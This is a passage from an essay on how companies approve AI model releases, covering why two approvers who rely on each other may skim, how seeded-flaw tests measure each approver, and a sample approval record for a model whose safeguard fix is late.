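Two approvers who rely on each other can catch fewer flaws than one working alone, even though adding a second approver is the most obvious remedy. Suppose Ines and a colleague must both approve every release, 20 flawed proposals arrive each year, and a careful check takes two hours and catches 80% of flaws. Working alone, Ines would stop 16 of the 20 by checking carefully. If she believes her colleague already stops 16, she can expect her own careful checks to stop only about three more and take just as long, so she skims the proposals to make time for her other work.

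Her colleague makes the same calculation about her. Each decision looks sensible on its own, and neither person can tell that the other is skimming, because each sees only the other's signature. The second signer is in a particularly weak position because she already knows that someone she respects has approved.

Sharing a decision can also make people feel less responsible for it. One workshop participant felt safer about their decisions because they could share responsibility for the outcome with their partner, which was only an AI. If an AI wrote the proposal, using another AI as the second approver adds a further risk. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they oversee.

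A company can reduce this by giving the two approvers different jobs. If Ines checks the test results and her colleague checks the safeguards, each knows that nobody else will do her part. But then only one person looks for each kind of flaw. For the most dangerous releases, it may be worth having both check everything. Neither should then see the other's decision before making her own. The company should also test them separately with seeded flaws, because a joint score could hide that one of them is doing all the work.

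### One record for the role and the person

All of this is easier if each approval leaves a good record. Here is what Ines might write about the model that Ruth approved in March:

| | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | Existing customers may keep using the model |
| **Role** | Release approver |
| **Holder** | Ines, head of security testing, acting as deputy |
| **Source of authority** | The written terms of the role, under which the deputy acts until the company appoints a successor |
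| **Evidence seen** | The full March test report and all incident reports since then, but not the outside supplier's logs |
| **Time spent** | 2 hours 40 minutes on the file and 30 minutes questioning the developers |
| **Reasons** | The developers have twice promised to fix the safeguards and the fix is late. Nobody has exploited the weakness so far. One attack that used it would be enough to withdraw the model |
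| **Conditions** | No new customers. The developers deliver the fix by 15 December, and the evaluation team retests it and reports to the release approver |
| **Expiry** | 31 December, the end date that Ruth set in March |

The record shows who decided and on what authority, and it can also reveal a conflict of interest. Ines runs security testing, so if her team ran some of the March tests, someone else should review those results.

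The evidence entry is most useful if it includes what the approver didn't see. Her successor will then know where to start, and an investigator won't assume that she read the supplier's logs. The software should record the time spent where possible, because people are bad at remembering it and may be tempted to round up.

The company should be able to sort these records both by role and by holder. Sorting by role shows how well the gate has worked over the years, whoever was in charge, while sorting by holder lets the company compare Ruth with Ines. Suppose Ruth caught 45 of 60 seeded flaws (75%) in her last year and Ines catches 33 of 60 (55%) in her first. The average for the role, 65%, hides the difference of 20 percentage points between them. With so few flaws, the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 36 points.

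The comparison is fair only if the two sets of flaws were equally hard to spot. Reusing the flaws from Ruth's test would solve that, but Ines may have come across some of them while she was head of security testing, and TSA's inspectors would throw out the results for any she had already seen. If the records show that Ines had twice as many proposals to review and spent half as long on each, the company should look at her workload before it blames her.

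The company should also look up how Ruth did in her first year. If she, too, caught only 33 of 60, Ines is doing as well as anyone has at that stage, and the company needs to prepare its new approvers better.
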